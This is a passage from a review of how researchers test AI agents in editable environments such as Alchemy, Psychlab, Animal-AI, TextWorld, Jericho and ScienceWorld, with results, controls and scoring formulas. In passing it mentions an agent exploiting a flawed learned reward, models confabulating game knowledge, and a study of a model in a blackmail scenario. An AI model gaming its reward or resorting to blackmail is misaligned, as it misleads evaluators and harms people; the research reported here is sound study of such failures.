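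In another experiment, the researchers changed the chemistry after ten trials without telling the models. This rule edit made everything the models had noted about the potions unreliable. When given summaries and part of the rules, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 returned to their earlier level of performance, while o4-mini and GPT-4o did no better than the random heuristic. Without this help, the performance of Gemini and Claude also dropped sharply. The experiment ran ten episodes per condition, enough to detect only large differences, and tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its results are a poor guide to current models.

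The models did better in Feature World, a simpler game by the same researchers. The player must find an object with a property that earns a reward, such as being blue, without being told which property that is. It can pick up only as many objects as a perfect player might need. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched perfect play. When the reward depended on two properties together, only Gemini 2.5 Pro kept up its performance as the number of colours grew. Choosing an informative experiment was apparently easier for these models than combining results over many trials.

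*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) gives a transformer example transformations from one chemistry and has it predict what a stone will become after a given sequence of potions. The model chooses neither the examples nor the questions, so a wrong answer can't be due to poor exploration.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, study only the choice of experiments. Their agent picks any stone and potion at each step, earns nothing for valuable stones, and succeeds if a model can predict further transformations from the data it has collected. One simple training method is to reward the agent for surprise, meaning results to which a predictive model gave a low probability. If h is what the agent has seen, s the next result and θ the hidden rules, the average surprise is

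E[−log p(s | h)] = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ).

The expected surprise of a result is the sum of the information it gives about the rules and the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew them. In ordinary Alchemy this randomness is zero, so the agent learns the most by seeking surprise, and agents rewarded for surprise did well. The researchers then made one type of stone in each episode change at random when dipped. If such a stone has eight equally likely outcomes, every dip gives three bits of surprise, however well the agent knows the rules. In this version, agents rewarded for surprise did worse than agents that picked at random. Agents did well in both versions when their reward was based on how much each result improved predictions of later ones.

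The random stones also made the researchers' exact ideal observer impractical, because it discards every chemistry that conflicts with an observation. They instead used a trained network both to calculate the rewards and to judge the collected data. If that network misjudges some results, the agent may learn to collect data that the network wrongly rates as informative, and the final score won't show the error.

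## Psychlab and Animal-AI: laboratory tests from psychology for artificial agents

In Alchemy, researchers can calculate what a perfect player would have inferred and measure an agent against that. Psychologists who study infants and animals have no such benchmark and can't get explanations from their subjects, so they rely on control conditions, which differ from the main test in a single respect. Suppose a crow watches someone hide food under one of two cups and then picks the right cup. It may have remembered where the food went or smelled it. In the control condition, someone hides the food while the crow can't see. If the crow still usually picks the right cup, memory isn't needed to explain the first result.

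This method also suits artificial agents that can't answer questions, but some of its usual assumptions fail. A researcher testing a monkey can normally assume that it wants food and can walk around an obstacle to get it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the first description of a simulator for such tests, warns that researchers can't assume this of artificial systems. Researchers therefore need extra controls for skills that any animal already has. However, an artificial agent doesn't tire, can complete thousands of trials, and doesn't learn from the test if the researcher freezes its network.

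### A monitor inside a game

*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) describes a virtual psychology laboratory that DeepMind's researchers built inside DeepMind Lab, a 3D game world in which they already trained agents. The agent stands on a platform in front of a large computer monitor. It can look around freely, and it answers by turning its gaze to something on the screen. A person can take the same test by steering the view with a mouse. The experimenter writes a short script that places images on the monitor, sets timers to show or remove them, and specifies what earns a reward.

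Leibo and colleagues built Psychlab because the rich 3D worlds used to train agents are poorly suited to diagnosing their abilities. A game of laser tag draws on several abilities at once and can be won in several ways, so the score doesn't reveal which abilities an agent has. Psychologists have spent about 150 years designing tasks that isolate one ability, and Psychlab lets researchers give those tasks to artificial agents.

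### Measuring eyesight with a broken ring

One of these tasks measures visual acuity, the ability to tell small shapes apart. It uses the Landolt C, a ring with a gap, which also appears on opticians' charts. The agent looks at a red cross to start a trial, a C appears, and the agent reports which way the gap faces. A correct trial earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

The size and contrast of the C depend on how well the agent has been doing, an arrangement psychologists call a staircase procedure. The stimuli form a series of levels from easy to hard. If the agent is at level c, the program draws each new trial with equal probability from level c, from level c + 1, or from a random level between 1 and c. The agent moves up if it gets at least 75 percent of the trials from level c + 1 right, and down if it gets fewer than 50 percent of the trials from level c right. According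 to the paper, the program makes each decision after c trials from the relevant level. A single lucky guess can therefore lift an agent off level 1, but an agent at level 10 can move up only after ten trials from level 11. Each three-minute episode starts again at level 1.

The procedure concentrates trials near the limit of what the subject can see, and the random easier trials supply data for the rest of the range. It also works as a curriculum for an agent that is still learning, because the C stays large until the agent has learned what to do with it.

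Plotting accuracy against size gives a psychometric curve. In an invented example, the gap in the C can face four ways, so guessing gives 25 percent. An agent gets 98 percent right when the C is 32 pixels high, 90 percent at 16, 60 percent at 8, and 27 percent at 4. Its threshold, the size at which a straight line between the 8-pixel and 16-pixel points crosses 75 percent, is 12 pixels. A researcher who needs an agent to read 10-pixel signs can see from the curve that this one will often get them wrong, which its average score of 69 percent wouldn't show.

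The large Cs also serve as a control condition. An agent that gets 98 percent of them right can start a trial, has learned what earns a reward, and can turn its gaze to the answer, so if it fails on small Cs, the cause must be their size. If an agent scores 25 percent at every size, its scores don't show whether it fails because of the size of the Cs or because it lacks one of these abilities.

### One agent and one person

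Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, then a state-of-the-art agent, which learns extra tasks alongside the main one, such as predicting the next reward. It received 84-by-84-pixel images. They compared it with a single expert human observer, who was also one of the paper's authors. One person is enough to check that the tests reproduce well-known human results, but not to show how an agent ranks among people.

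UNREAL's acuity curve had the same S shape as the person's, but UNREAL was less accurate, even when the person also saw only 84 by 84 pixels. The pictures must therefore have contained information that UNREAL didn't use, so a researcher can't infer an agent's acuity from its input resolution. UNREAL was also less accurate than the person at moderate contrasts, but more accurate at the lowest ones.

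The person's results at different resolutions are harder to interpret because lowering the resolution was a fat-hand edit that also shrank the game window, and everything in it, on the physical screen. The developers separated the two settings in the version they released.

On some tasks, the UNREAL agent performed surprisingly like a person. In a Glass pattern, pairs of dots line up to suggest circles, and the experimenter can lower the pattern's coherence by adding random dots, which makes it harder to see. Both UNREAL and the person needed about half the full coherence to spot the pattern reliably, and both failed when each pair had one white and one black dot.

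In visual search, a person and the agent UNREAL differed in search time but not noticeably in accuracy, since both found the target nearly every time. When the target differed from the other items only in colour or only in orientation, the person found it equally fast however many items were on the screen. When only a combination of features set it apart, the person took longer with each added item, as people usually do. UNREAL's search time did not depend on the number of items in either case.

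UNREAL performed at chance on three tasks: judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, noticing a change between two displays, and keeping track of several moving objects. Leibo and colleagues conclude that it has considerable difficulty combining information over time, although its network has a memory. That fits the results, but UNREAL was at chance even at the easiest levels, so it may never have learned what the tasks required. Researchers taught macaques the moving-dots task in four stages, beginning with just looking at a fixed point, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that similar stages might help agents. Until someone tries this, the results show only that UNREAL didn't learn these tasks from reward alone.

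### Large targets and a change to the agent

Because UNREAL had poor acuity, Leibo and colleagues asked how size affects its learning. They trained it to look at a letter E that appeared in one of two places, and it learned much faster when the letter was large. They then showed it two objects together, a target worth 2 points and a lure worth 1. UNREAL tended to learn to choose the target when the two were the same size, but it tended to settle on the lure when the lure was larger.

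The experiment suggests that the agent learned about the large object first and then got stuck, though someone who watched only the trained agent might conclude that it valued the lure more. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the network's design is the cause. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, and training adds up the adjustments from every location, so a large object that goes with a reward causes a larger adjustment. They didn't test this explanation against a network without shared filters.

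If larger objects are easier to learn about, enlarging whatever the agent is looking at should help. The researchers rendered the picture at 168 by 168 pixels and kept only 84 rows and 84 columns, spaced densely in the centre and sparsely at the edges. This roughly imitates the fovea, the sharp central part of the retina. An object in the centre can appear up to twice as wide as before, without a larger network. With this change, UNREAL scored higher on all eight laser tag levels, where players usually look straight at what they want to hit.

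Few experiments in this field have led so directly to a better agent. However, the change also gave the agent finer detail in the centre of the picture, which could have helped by itself. Magnifying the centre of the ordinary 84-pixel picture without adding detail would show how much of the gain comes from size.

### The arena and its configuration file

Animal-AI simulates an animal laboratory rather than a screen. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the current design. The agent is a ball with the skin of a hedgehog, panda or pig, in a fenced arena of 40 by 40 units. It sees the arena from its own position and has nine actions, which combine moving forwards or backwards with turning 6 degrees left or right. Green and yellow balls are rewards, but only the green ones end the episode. A red "death zone" takes away a point and ends the episode. The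 experimenter can add walls, ramps, tunnels, blocks to push, a button that releases food, and signs.

A YAML text file describes each arena. It lists the objects with their positions, sizes and colours, and sets a time limit and a pass mark. It can also freeze the agent for a number of steps, so that the agent has to watch before it acts. The file can turn off the lights for chosen intervals too, during which the agent receives a blank picture.

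Overlapping objects can distort a result in Animal-AI, because the program moves the later one in the list somewhere else. Voudouris and colleagues show a ramp that was meant to stand beside a wall but ended up in a corner. Their graphical editor marks overlaps in red, but an experimenter who writes the file by hand has to check the arena for them.

The pass mark can also make a test depend on speed. With a time limit of t steps, the agent loses 1/t of a point at every step. If t is 500, an agent that reaches a 1-point goal after 300 steps finishes with 0.4 points, so it fails at a pass mark of 0.5 even though it found the goal. An experimenter who isn't interested in speed should set the mark at the lowest score an agent can have after collecting everything.

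The accompanying testbed has ten levels, each with 30 tasks in three variants, for a total of 900 arenas.

| Level | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reaching rewards in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choosing between rewards |
| 3. Static obstacles | Finding rewards behind objects |
| 4. Avoidance | Getting past harmful zones |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Inferring where a reward must be, or reaching one that rests on something |
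| 6. Generalization | Earlier tasks with new colours and other surface changes |
| 7. Internal modelling | Earlier tasks with the lights off at times |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Finding a reward that has gone out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Comparing amounts of food |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Using blocks to get at a reward |

### The competition and the children

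The 2019 Animal-AI Olympics used this testbed to evaluate agents. Teams received an arena with all the possible objects but didn't see the tests in advance. The winner, Trrrrr, was a modified PPO agent trained for 70 million steps. The runner-up, ironbar, was also based on PPO and trained for 20 million steps.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compared the best of these agents with children aged 6 to 10, using data from 59 children who each played four tasks per level. The children did significantly better overall, but accounts of the exceptions differ. Voudouris and colleagues report that the two top agents beat the children at food retrieval and roughly matched them on preferences. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which introduces a variant with a limbed agent, lists food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity as the levels where the best agents were not significantly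 worse. The children also found numerosity, object permanence and causal reasoning difficult.

Voudouris and colleagues later ran more agents on the testbed and worked out where each would have finished among 64 entries. Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its world and plans with it, would have come 25th. An agent with a few hand-written rules, such as "approach food" and "if stuck, turn", would have come 27th. An agent that acted at random would have come 60th, and a standard PPO agent 61st.

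Dreamer-v3 and PPO had an advantage in these rankings. Their 25 million training steps included one variant of every task, so they had already seen 300 of the 900 test arenas, while the competitors had seen none. But PPO's poor result is weak evidence about the algorithm, since Trrrrr and ironbar also used PPO, with different training arenas and, in the winner's case, much more training.

### Where did the goal go?

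Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests for it with a task based on one for apes and other primates. The agent can't move while a green goal drops out of sight behind one of three walls. Once released, the agent has to climb one of three ramps to reach the goal. It can't climb back out, so it can choose only once.

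An agent could pass or fail this test for many reasons, and no single control can separate them all.

| What the agent may be doing | Hidden goal, three equal walls | The test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't climb ramps or steer well | Fails | It also fails with transparent walls, or with a ramp and a goal in plain view |
| It approaches only goals it can see | Usually fails | It succeeds when the walls are transparent or missing |
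| It goes to where it last saw the goal | Passes | It fails when the lights go out before the goal turns to one side |
| It goes behind the largest wall | Can only guess | It passes many tests with one large wall, but fails here |

The lights-out test comes from an experiment with day-old chicks. The goal rolls away from the agent, and the lights go out while the goal is still equally far from both sides of the arena, so the place where the agent last saw it doesn't show which side it went to. When the lights come back on, the goal is out of sight. In some versions, only one wall is big enough to hide it, so it must be behind that wall. Another test uses a grid of 4, 8 or 12 holes, and the goal falls into one of them. In the control version, the holes are too shallow to hide it.

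Together, these tests rule out each simple strategy in the table, but not every combination of them. An agent that goes to where it last saw the goal, or behind the largest wall if the lights have been off, would pass the cup and grid tests and many of the chick tests. Ruling out this combination would require chick tests where the largest wall is on the wrong side.

Voudouris and colleagues gave 4,202 tasks to ten trained agents, five based on PPO and five on Dreamer-v3, and gave 51 of these tasks to 30 children aged 4 to 7. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of them passed.

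| Player | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Rule-based agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The rule-based agent has no memory, so it can't have object permanence, but it passed nearly half of the hidden chick tests. An agent that could navigate well and picked a side at random would do about as well. Beating random actions is therefore not enough to show object permanence. In the cup test, an agent that could climb and picked a ramp at random would pass a third of the time, while random actions passed only 7 percent. The researchers also require an agent to beat the rule-based one, and only the children did so consistently.

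Dreamer 3 shows the clearest contrast, scoring 70 percent on the visible grid and 6 percent on the hidden one. But it had trained on all the visible tasks and none of the hidden ones, so part of the gap may be due to the hidden arenas being unfamiliar. Dreamer 4 had practised on some hidden tasks, and it did almost as well on hidden chick tests as on visible ones. This small gap is not good evidence of object permanence, because both scores are well below the rule-based agent's. Many of the other failures are not evidence about object permanence either. Dreamer 3 passed only 1 percent of the visible cup tests and 18 percent of basic tasks such as walking to a goal, though it had trained on both.

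The children did better on the hidden cups than on the visible ones, which should have been easier, though the difference isn't significant. This may be because they played the visible version during the tutorial, when they were still learning the controls. Practice may also have raised scores on the edited games in the HackAtari human study. Playing some control tasks in the middle of the test would have avoided this problem.

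### What does a failure or a success mean?

Psychologists' tests rarely measure only the ability they are named after. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) describe how an agent that understands hidden objects might fail because it takes a long route and runs out of time, while one that doesn't might pass because it was once rewarded for going forwards and then turning left.

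An agent's low score can also reflect the order of its training. Voudouris and colleagues recreated the operant chamber, in which an animal presses a lever for food, using a button that releases a goal. PPO didn't learn to press the button without a curriculum. With a curriculum that started the agent right in front of the button and then further away at later stages, PPO learned to solve some versions, though not significantly more than an agent acting at random. Dreamer-v3 learned the task either way, but did better with the curriculum.

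Burden and colleagues reply to the problem with statistics. They describe each task by what it demands and infer an agent's abilities from the whole pattern of successes and failures. For simple tasks that involve reaching a goal, their formula for the probability of success is

P = σ(N − d(1 + b/2) + e) × σ(V − s).

Here N is the agent's ability to navigate, d the distance to the goal, and b the goal's position (0 in front, ½ to the side, 1 behind). The term e is positive if the goal is on the side the agent favours and negative if it is on the other. V is the agent's eyesight, and s is larger for smaller goals. The function σ turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1. The two parts are multiplied because good eyesight can't make up for an inability to move. An agent with N = 4, V = 1.5 and no preferred side would reach a goal with d = 2 and s = 0.5 about 64 percent of the time if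 the goal is in front, and 53 percent if it is behind. The full model also allows for random errors. Burden and colleagues infer the values of N, V and the side bias that best explain the results.

They applied this to 68 competition entries on 69 simple tasks. Two entries, Juohmaru and AirbrainNM, both passed 54 percent of the tasks. The estimates suggest that Juohmaru navigated better (2.5 against 1.5) and saw less well (0.9 against 1.3), but they are uncertain enough that the two may not differ. For entries that passed between 20 and 70 percent of the tasks, the profiles predicted unseen results better than the plain average. The formula fits the best entries less well because the highest possible value of V is 1.9, which limits its predictions to 87 percent, while the top entries passed 99 percent.

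To test the method against known answers, one team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tests, and another team tried to infer from the results what each agent was like. The second team was right about three quarters of the time and was good at finding a specific weakness, such as trouble with ramps, in an agent that did understand hidden objects. But it mistook two "fraudsters", which went to where they had last seen the goal, for agents with object permanence. Only the chick tests could expose them, and these made up 36 of the 586 tests with a hidden goal, so failing all of them barely changes the overall pattern. Burden and colleagues conclude that such decisive tests should count for more. Researchers can give them more weight only after thinking of the shortcut, as they must to design the controls.

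Experimenters could also look at how agents fail. The simulator records an agent's position at every step. The 2024 study analysed these paths but didn't report the results. In the cup test, an agent that climbs the wrong ramp has made a different mistake from one that never leaves the platform. Counting only the runs in which an agent climbed a ramp would remove much of the effect of clumsy steering.

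Voudouris and colleagues also cite a 2024 evaluation by Mecattaf and colleagues, which tested multimodal language models, which take both text and images, in the same arena. An experimenter can explain the task to such a model in words, so a failure can't be due to the model not having been told the task. But the classic tests are widely described in print, so a model may already know the right answer to a standard layout. Experimenters can address this by varying the layouts, which is easy to do with the configuration files. The results for PPO, UNREAL and Dreamer-v3 are from 2018 to 2024 and are weak evidence of what newer systems would do.

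### What the experimenter can and cannot set

In Psychlab, the experimenter controls nearly everything that matters to the task, including the size, contrast, number, position and timing of the stimuli. This control is possible because the task takes place on a flat screen, which the agent can only look at. Success on such tasks may not carry over to a world with depth and obstacles, although the laser tag result shows that findings sometimes do carry over.

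Animal-AI lets the agent move among solid objects but gives the experimenter less direct control. The configuration file sets the layout, the colours of most objects, the delays and the lights. A block's type fixes its mass, at 1 for a light block and 2 for a heavy one. The file describes the arena at the start of an episode, and the physics engine and preset timers determine what happens after that. To make a goal change course in the dark, the experimenter has to arrange ramps and walls that redirect it, whereas in Toybox one could pause the game and overwrite an object's position.

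Neither simulator can ensure that an agent wants the reward or understands the task. Animal psychologists address these problems by withholding food before a test and training the animal in small steps. Animal-AI deducts points as time passes to imitate hunger, and its curricula imitate the training. Experimenters also control an artificial agent's entire past, which is impossible with a child or a crow. Training many copies of an agent that differ in one kind of experience, such as whether they ever saw a goal disappear, would show whether an ability depends on that experience.

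## Text games with a readable world state for language-model agents

In a text game, a language model can both receive instructions and act in words. The program prints a description of a place, the player types a command such as "open mailbox", and the program prints what happens. The program also keeps a record of every place and object, including those the player hasn't found yet. Text games, also called interactive fiction, became popular in the early 1980s with Infocom's Zork, and researchers now use them to test agents built on language models.

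### One description, three worlds

In a hypothetical game, the player has to fetch a lantern from a cellar. The game begins: "You are in a study. There is a desk with a closed drawer. To the north is a closed oak door. To the east is the hall." The program stores the world as a longer list of facts, including that the key is in the drawer, the oak door is locked, and the lantern is in the cellar behind that door. Neither the key nor the lock appears in the opening text, so an experimenter can change either fact without changing that text.

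| Version | Edited fact | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Open drawer, take key, unlock door, open door, go north, take lantern |
| 2 | The key is on the hall table | Go east, take key, go west, unlock door, open door, go north, take lantern |
| 3 | The door is not locked | Open door, go north, take lantern |

The experimenter knows when an agent could first notice each edit. In version 2, that is when it opens the empty drawer or sees the key in the hall, and in version 3, it is when it tries the door. Any difference in behaviour before that point is due to chance, and a consistent difference after it is a response to the new text. An agent that reads the replies will search elsewhere when the drawer is empty, while one that recites a routine may go on to type "unlock door" without a key. The experimenter can't tell these agents apart in version 1, because both fetch the lantern.

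Starting with the drawer isn't a mistake in version 3, because the agent can't know that the door is unlocked before trying it. A fair test of knowledge has to allow for what the agent has had a chance to find out.

### How TextWorld builds a game from facts

TextWorld, a program from Microsoft Research, generates games from lists of facts. The paper *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a kitchen that contains a table, a fridge and an apple. The state includes the facts at(P, kitchen), where P is the player, and in(apple, fridge). Rules determine what can happen. The rule for taking food from a container applies if the player and the container are in the same room, the container is open, and the food is inside. It deletes the fact that the food is in the container, adds the fact that the player is carrying it, and leaves the other facts unchanged.

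The paper's prose describes the fridge as closed, but its formula lists it as open, and this difference changes which commands have an effect. According to the formula, the player can close the fridge or take the apple. If the fridge were closed, opening it would be the only command that changed anything.

The engine finds the possible commands by checking every rule against the current facts. It can repeat this for each resulting state to work out whether a game can still be won. This would be useful after an edit, which can make a game unsolvable, as sometimes happened in CausalWorld.

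TextWorld can also build a game backwards from its ending. To make a quest that ends with eating an apple, it puts the apple in the player's hands, then creates a fridge, moves the apple into it and closes the door. The game starts from this state, and the player solves it by opening the fridge, taking the apple and eating it. Each action must produce a fact that the next one needs, which keeps pointless steps out of the quest.

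In TextWorld, the experimenter sets the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest, and how much the instructions reveal. The instructions may list every step, give only the last one, or leave the player to work out the goal. TextWorld can also track the remaining solution and give a positive reward when a command shortens it and a negative one when it gets longer. A researcher can use this to find the exact command where an agent went wrong.

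A separate part of the program turns the facts into text, so the wording can change while the world stays the same. Côté and colleagues print one game in two styles. In one, the player must put a tiny grape on a dusty bench, while in the other the grape is "adj9 snack3" and the bench is "adj44 stand0". A language model that wins the first version but loses the second was probably relying on what it knows about grapes and benches, although the odd names may also be harder to keep track of.

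### Jericho's object tree

*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, an interface to games written for human players, including Zork. These games store their world as a tree of objects. A room's children are the things in it, including the player, and the player's children are the things they carry. When the player picks up a lamp, the game changes the lamp's parent from the room to the player. Jericho reads this tree, so a researcher always knows where the player and the objects are.

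Jericho also uses the tree to find out which commands have an effect. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred have an effect at any one moment. Jericho narrows the search by filling templates such as "put _ in _" with the names of objects that are present. It saves the game, tries a command, checks whether the world has changed, restores the saved game and tries the next one. This occasionally misses a useful command, because some changes affect variables outside the tree.

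Hausknecht and colleagues list aids that include a fixed random seed, saving and loading, and the object tree, but no way to write to the tree. An experimenter therefore can't use them to move a lamp to a room where no player could have put it. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) describes a more thorough approach, in which researchers modified the games' source code to print the location and attributes of every relevant object. They also labelled actions in the games by moral significance, and later studies used these labels to measure harm.

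### Household tasks and school science

*ALFWorld* (2020) turns household tasks from ALFRED, a set of tasks for simulated robots in 3D scenes, into text games. The agent might have to heat an object or put a pillow in an armchair, and first has to find it among the cupboards and tables. Because the tasks exist in both text and visual versions, a researcher can test whether an agent that fails with pictures has trouble planning or trouble seeing, much as researchers did for the V-MPO agent with the symbolic version of Alchemy.

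*Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) describes ScienceWorld as a set of connected locations with over 200 kinds of object, which have properties such as temperature, conductivity and state of matter. Simple models of heat, electricity, chemistry and biology update these properties. Its 30 types of task include melting ice and building a circuit, and each has many variations.

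Properties that the text doesn't reveal are useful for testing whether an agent runs an experiment or answers from memory. In *ScienceWorld*, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) found that the language models of the time could easily give the conductivity of a known material but struggled to explain how to measure the conductivity of an unknown one. An agent with 1.5 million parameters, trained in the game for 100,000 steps, did better than a model with 11 billion parameters trained only on expert demonstrations. Both results are too old to show what current models can do, but the unknown material is still a good control because a model can't recall its conductivity.

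ScienceWorld varies less than its list of properties suggests. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the house always has the same ten rooms, and only the locations of task-relevant objects are uncertain. The possible locations vary far less than in ALFWorld, so an agent that has seen many episodes could learn where to look.

### Scores from 2025

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines these systems into a suite of 122 games and tests 34 language models on them. The models got almost no guidance beyond an instruction to finish the game with the highest score, and they had 100 commands per game. The table shows the best average score, out of 100, on each part of the suite. TextWorldExpress is a much faster rewrite of many TextWorld games.

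| Part of the suite | Games | Average length of a solution | Best ordinary model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 6 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 | 9.5 | 13.4 |

The 100-command limit makes the Jericho scores look worse than they are. A player who followed the official solutions would earn only 57 percent of the points in 100 commands, and the best model earned nearly a quarter of that. This is still a poor result, even allowing for the limit.

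ALFWorld has the shortest solutions but not the highest scores. Cui and colleagues blame much of this on its error messages. An agent can hold only one object at a time, and if it tries to pick up a second, the game replies that nothing happens, which is also its reply to a command it can't parse. The best agents often failed to work out that they had to put the first object down. A researcher could test this explanation by changing only the reply, to "You are already holding something". If scores rose sharply, that would mean the models struggle to infer the rule, not to plan the task.

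*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom games with a limit of 500 commands. It measured progress by checkpoints that every successful player must pass, because the games' own points often reward exploration more than progress in the story. Each model played with and without Infocom's official hint booklets, whose hints are graded and often cryptic. GPT-5 passed 38 percent of the checkpoints without hints and 70 percent with them, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 34 and 68 percent. The paper describes one run per model in each condition, so small differences between models mean little.

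The models could also restore any earlier point in the game, and Phan and colleagues found that they played notably better with this ability. Because the agent itself can save and restore the game here, its score measures how well it solves puzzles when it can undo mistakes, and is a poor guide to its behaviour when it can't.

The models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging current agents. Even then, TextWorld's easier games no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

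### Comparing what an agent believes with what is true

Phan and colleagues noticed that models lost track of their own past as a game went on. In Zork I, models were convinced they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room. In Wishbringer, most couldn't get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own transcript. The researchers could tell that the first error was a false belief because the game's record shows where the matchbook is.

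Experimenters can use such records to separate the possible causes of a failure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's belief about the current state, its preferences among possible outcomes, and the mechanism that turns the two into an action. In the invented game, an agent that never unlocks the door may think the key is still in the drawer, may know where the key is but not care about the lantern, or may know and care but still type the wrong command.

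The study uses a grid world described in text, for which the researchers know the true state and the best action at every step. They estimate the agent's beliefs by asking for them and by reading them from the network's internal activity, and they infer its preferences from its choices. They also edit its written reasoning and its internal activity. They report that edits to the reasoning text can strongly redirect the agent, whereas sentences written by a human had small and unstable effects in the blackmail study. The settings differ too much for either result to refute the other, so it would be useful to try both kinds of edit in one environment.

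Beliefs about hidden objects are best expressed as probabilities. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* describes a program that tracks these probabilities for the agent. The agent can ask where an object is and get a ranked list of places. Suppose a mug is in the cupboard with probability 0.5, on the counter with 0.3 and on the table with 0.2. If the agent opens the cupboard and finds no mug, the program sets the cupboard's probability to 0 and scales up the others to sum to 1, giving 0.6 for the counter and 0.4 for the table.

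If the mug turns out to be on the table, the belief wasn't necessarily bad. A researcher can judge such beliefs only over many games, by checking whether objects given a 0.6 probability of being in a place are there about 60 percent of the time. Alchemy's ideal observer provides a similar standard for beliefs about rules.

*Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent for keeping a good written record of the game's state. After each step, a judge compares the new record with the latest observation and computes

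score = N_new / (N_new + N_missing) × (1 − N_stale / N_total).

N_new is the number of newly revealed facts that the record includes correctly, and N_missing is the number it omits or gets wrong. N_stale counts old claims that the observation contradicts but the agent left in place, and N_total counts all claims in the record. If an observation reveals four facts, the agent records three of them, and two of the ten claims in its record are out of date, the score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

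This formula needs only the text the agent has seen, so it also works in worlds with no readable state. But it can't detect a false belief until an observation contradicts it. If an agent in version 2 of the invented game wrote that the key was in the drawer, the formula wouldn't penalize it until it opened the drawer. Comparing the record with the game's list of facts would show immediately that the agent had made this up.

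### Which object is the goal?

An experimenter who can add and remove objects can also test what goal an agent is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents an experiment with a language model in grid worlds that contain a key. In the first world, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent needs the key. In the second, there is no door, so the key is useless. In the third, two equally short paths lead to the goal, and a useless key lies on one of them. The researchers also ran the agent on the same grid without the key.

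The agent reliably used the key when it needed it, but useless keys also systematically affected its behaviour. The study used 100 runs for each of the first two worlds and 100 pairs of runs for the third.

The grid without a key is important because an agent may prefer one path for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a habit of going right before going down. In a hypothetical example, if the agent took the path with the key in 70 of 100 runs, and the same path in 50 of 100 runs without the key, the difference would be about 2.9 standard errors. If it took that path 70 times in both cases, the key would have had no measurable effect.

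An agent's tendency to take the path with the key doesn't yet show that it values keys. In most games a key opens something, so picking one up is a sensible precaution when it takes no extra steps. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could tell the agent that the grid has no doors, or make the path with the key longer by one step, then two, and see how many extra steps the agent will take. If it goes far out of its way for a key it knows is useless, caution is an unlikely explanation.

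### Walkthroughs in the training data

People have published solutions to famous games for decades, and language models learn from such text. Cui and colleagues found many references to Zork in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and strongly suspect that its predecessor and other models were trained on transcripts of the game. A model that has seen the solution may play well without understanding its situation, like an Atari agent that has memorized a sequence of button presses.

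*Playing With AI* (2026) tests six chatbots on Zork I for up to 500 moves per run. It acknowledges that the models may have seen walkthroughs in training, but argues that the test measures genuine problem-solving because the prompts contain no solutions. That argument works only if the models can't recall the solutions from training.

Some researchers ask a model about a game before it plays. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) applies a method from *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023). In the 2025 study, researchers ran the built-in solutions of 11 Jericho games for up to 300 steps, mapped the places the player passed through, and asked GPT-4.1-mini for routes between them without showing it the game. The model answered fewer than 20 percent of the questions correctly in every game, and fewer than 10 percent in eight of them.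 This is good evidence that this small model hadn't memorized the maps, but we can infer little from it about whether the model knew the puzzle solutions or what a larger model would know.

Knowing a game doesn't guarantee good play either. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of graphical adventure games, asked two models ten questions about specific situations. GPT-4o showed prior knowledge or made things up on three of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no prior knowledge, yet Claude played better. In one case, GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to do it in the game. Ten questions are too few to rule out prior knowledge in Claude, since a model that knew a quarter of the answers would still miss all ten about 6 percent of the time.

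GPT-5's progress in TextQuests nearly doubled with the hint booklets. The hints would have added little if it could already recall the solutions, so it probably lacked a usable memory of most of the puzzles. It may well have recalled some, though, and the hints may also have helped it use what it partly remembered.

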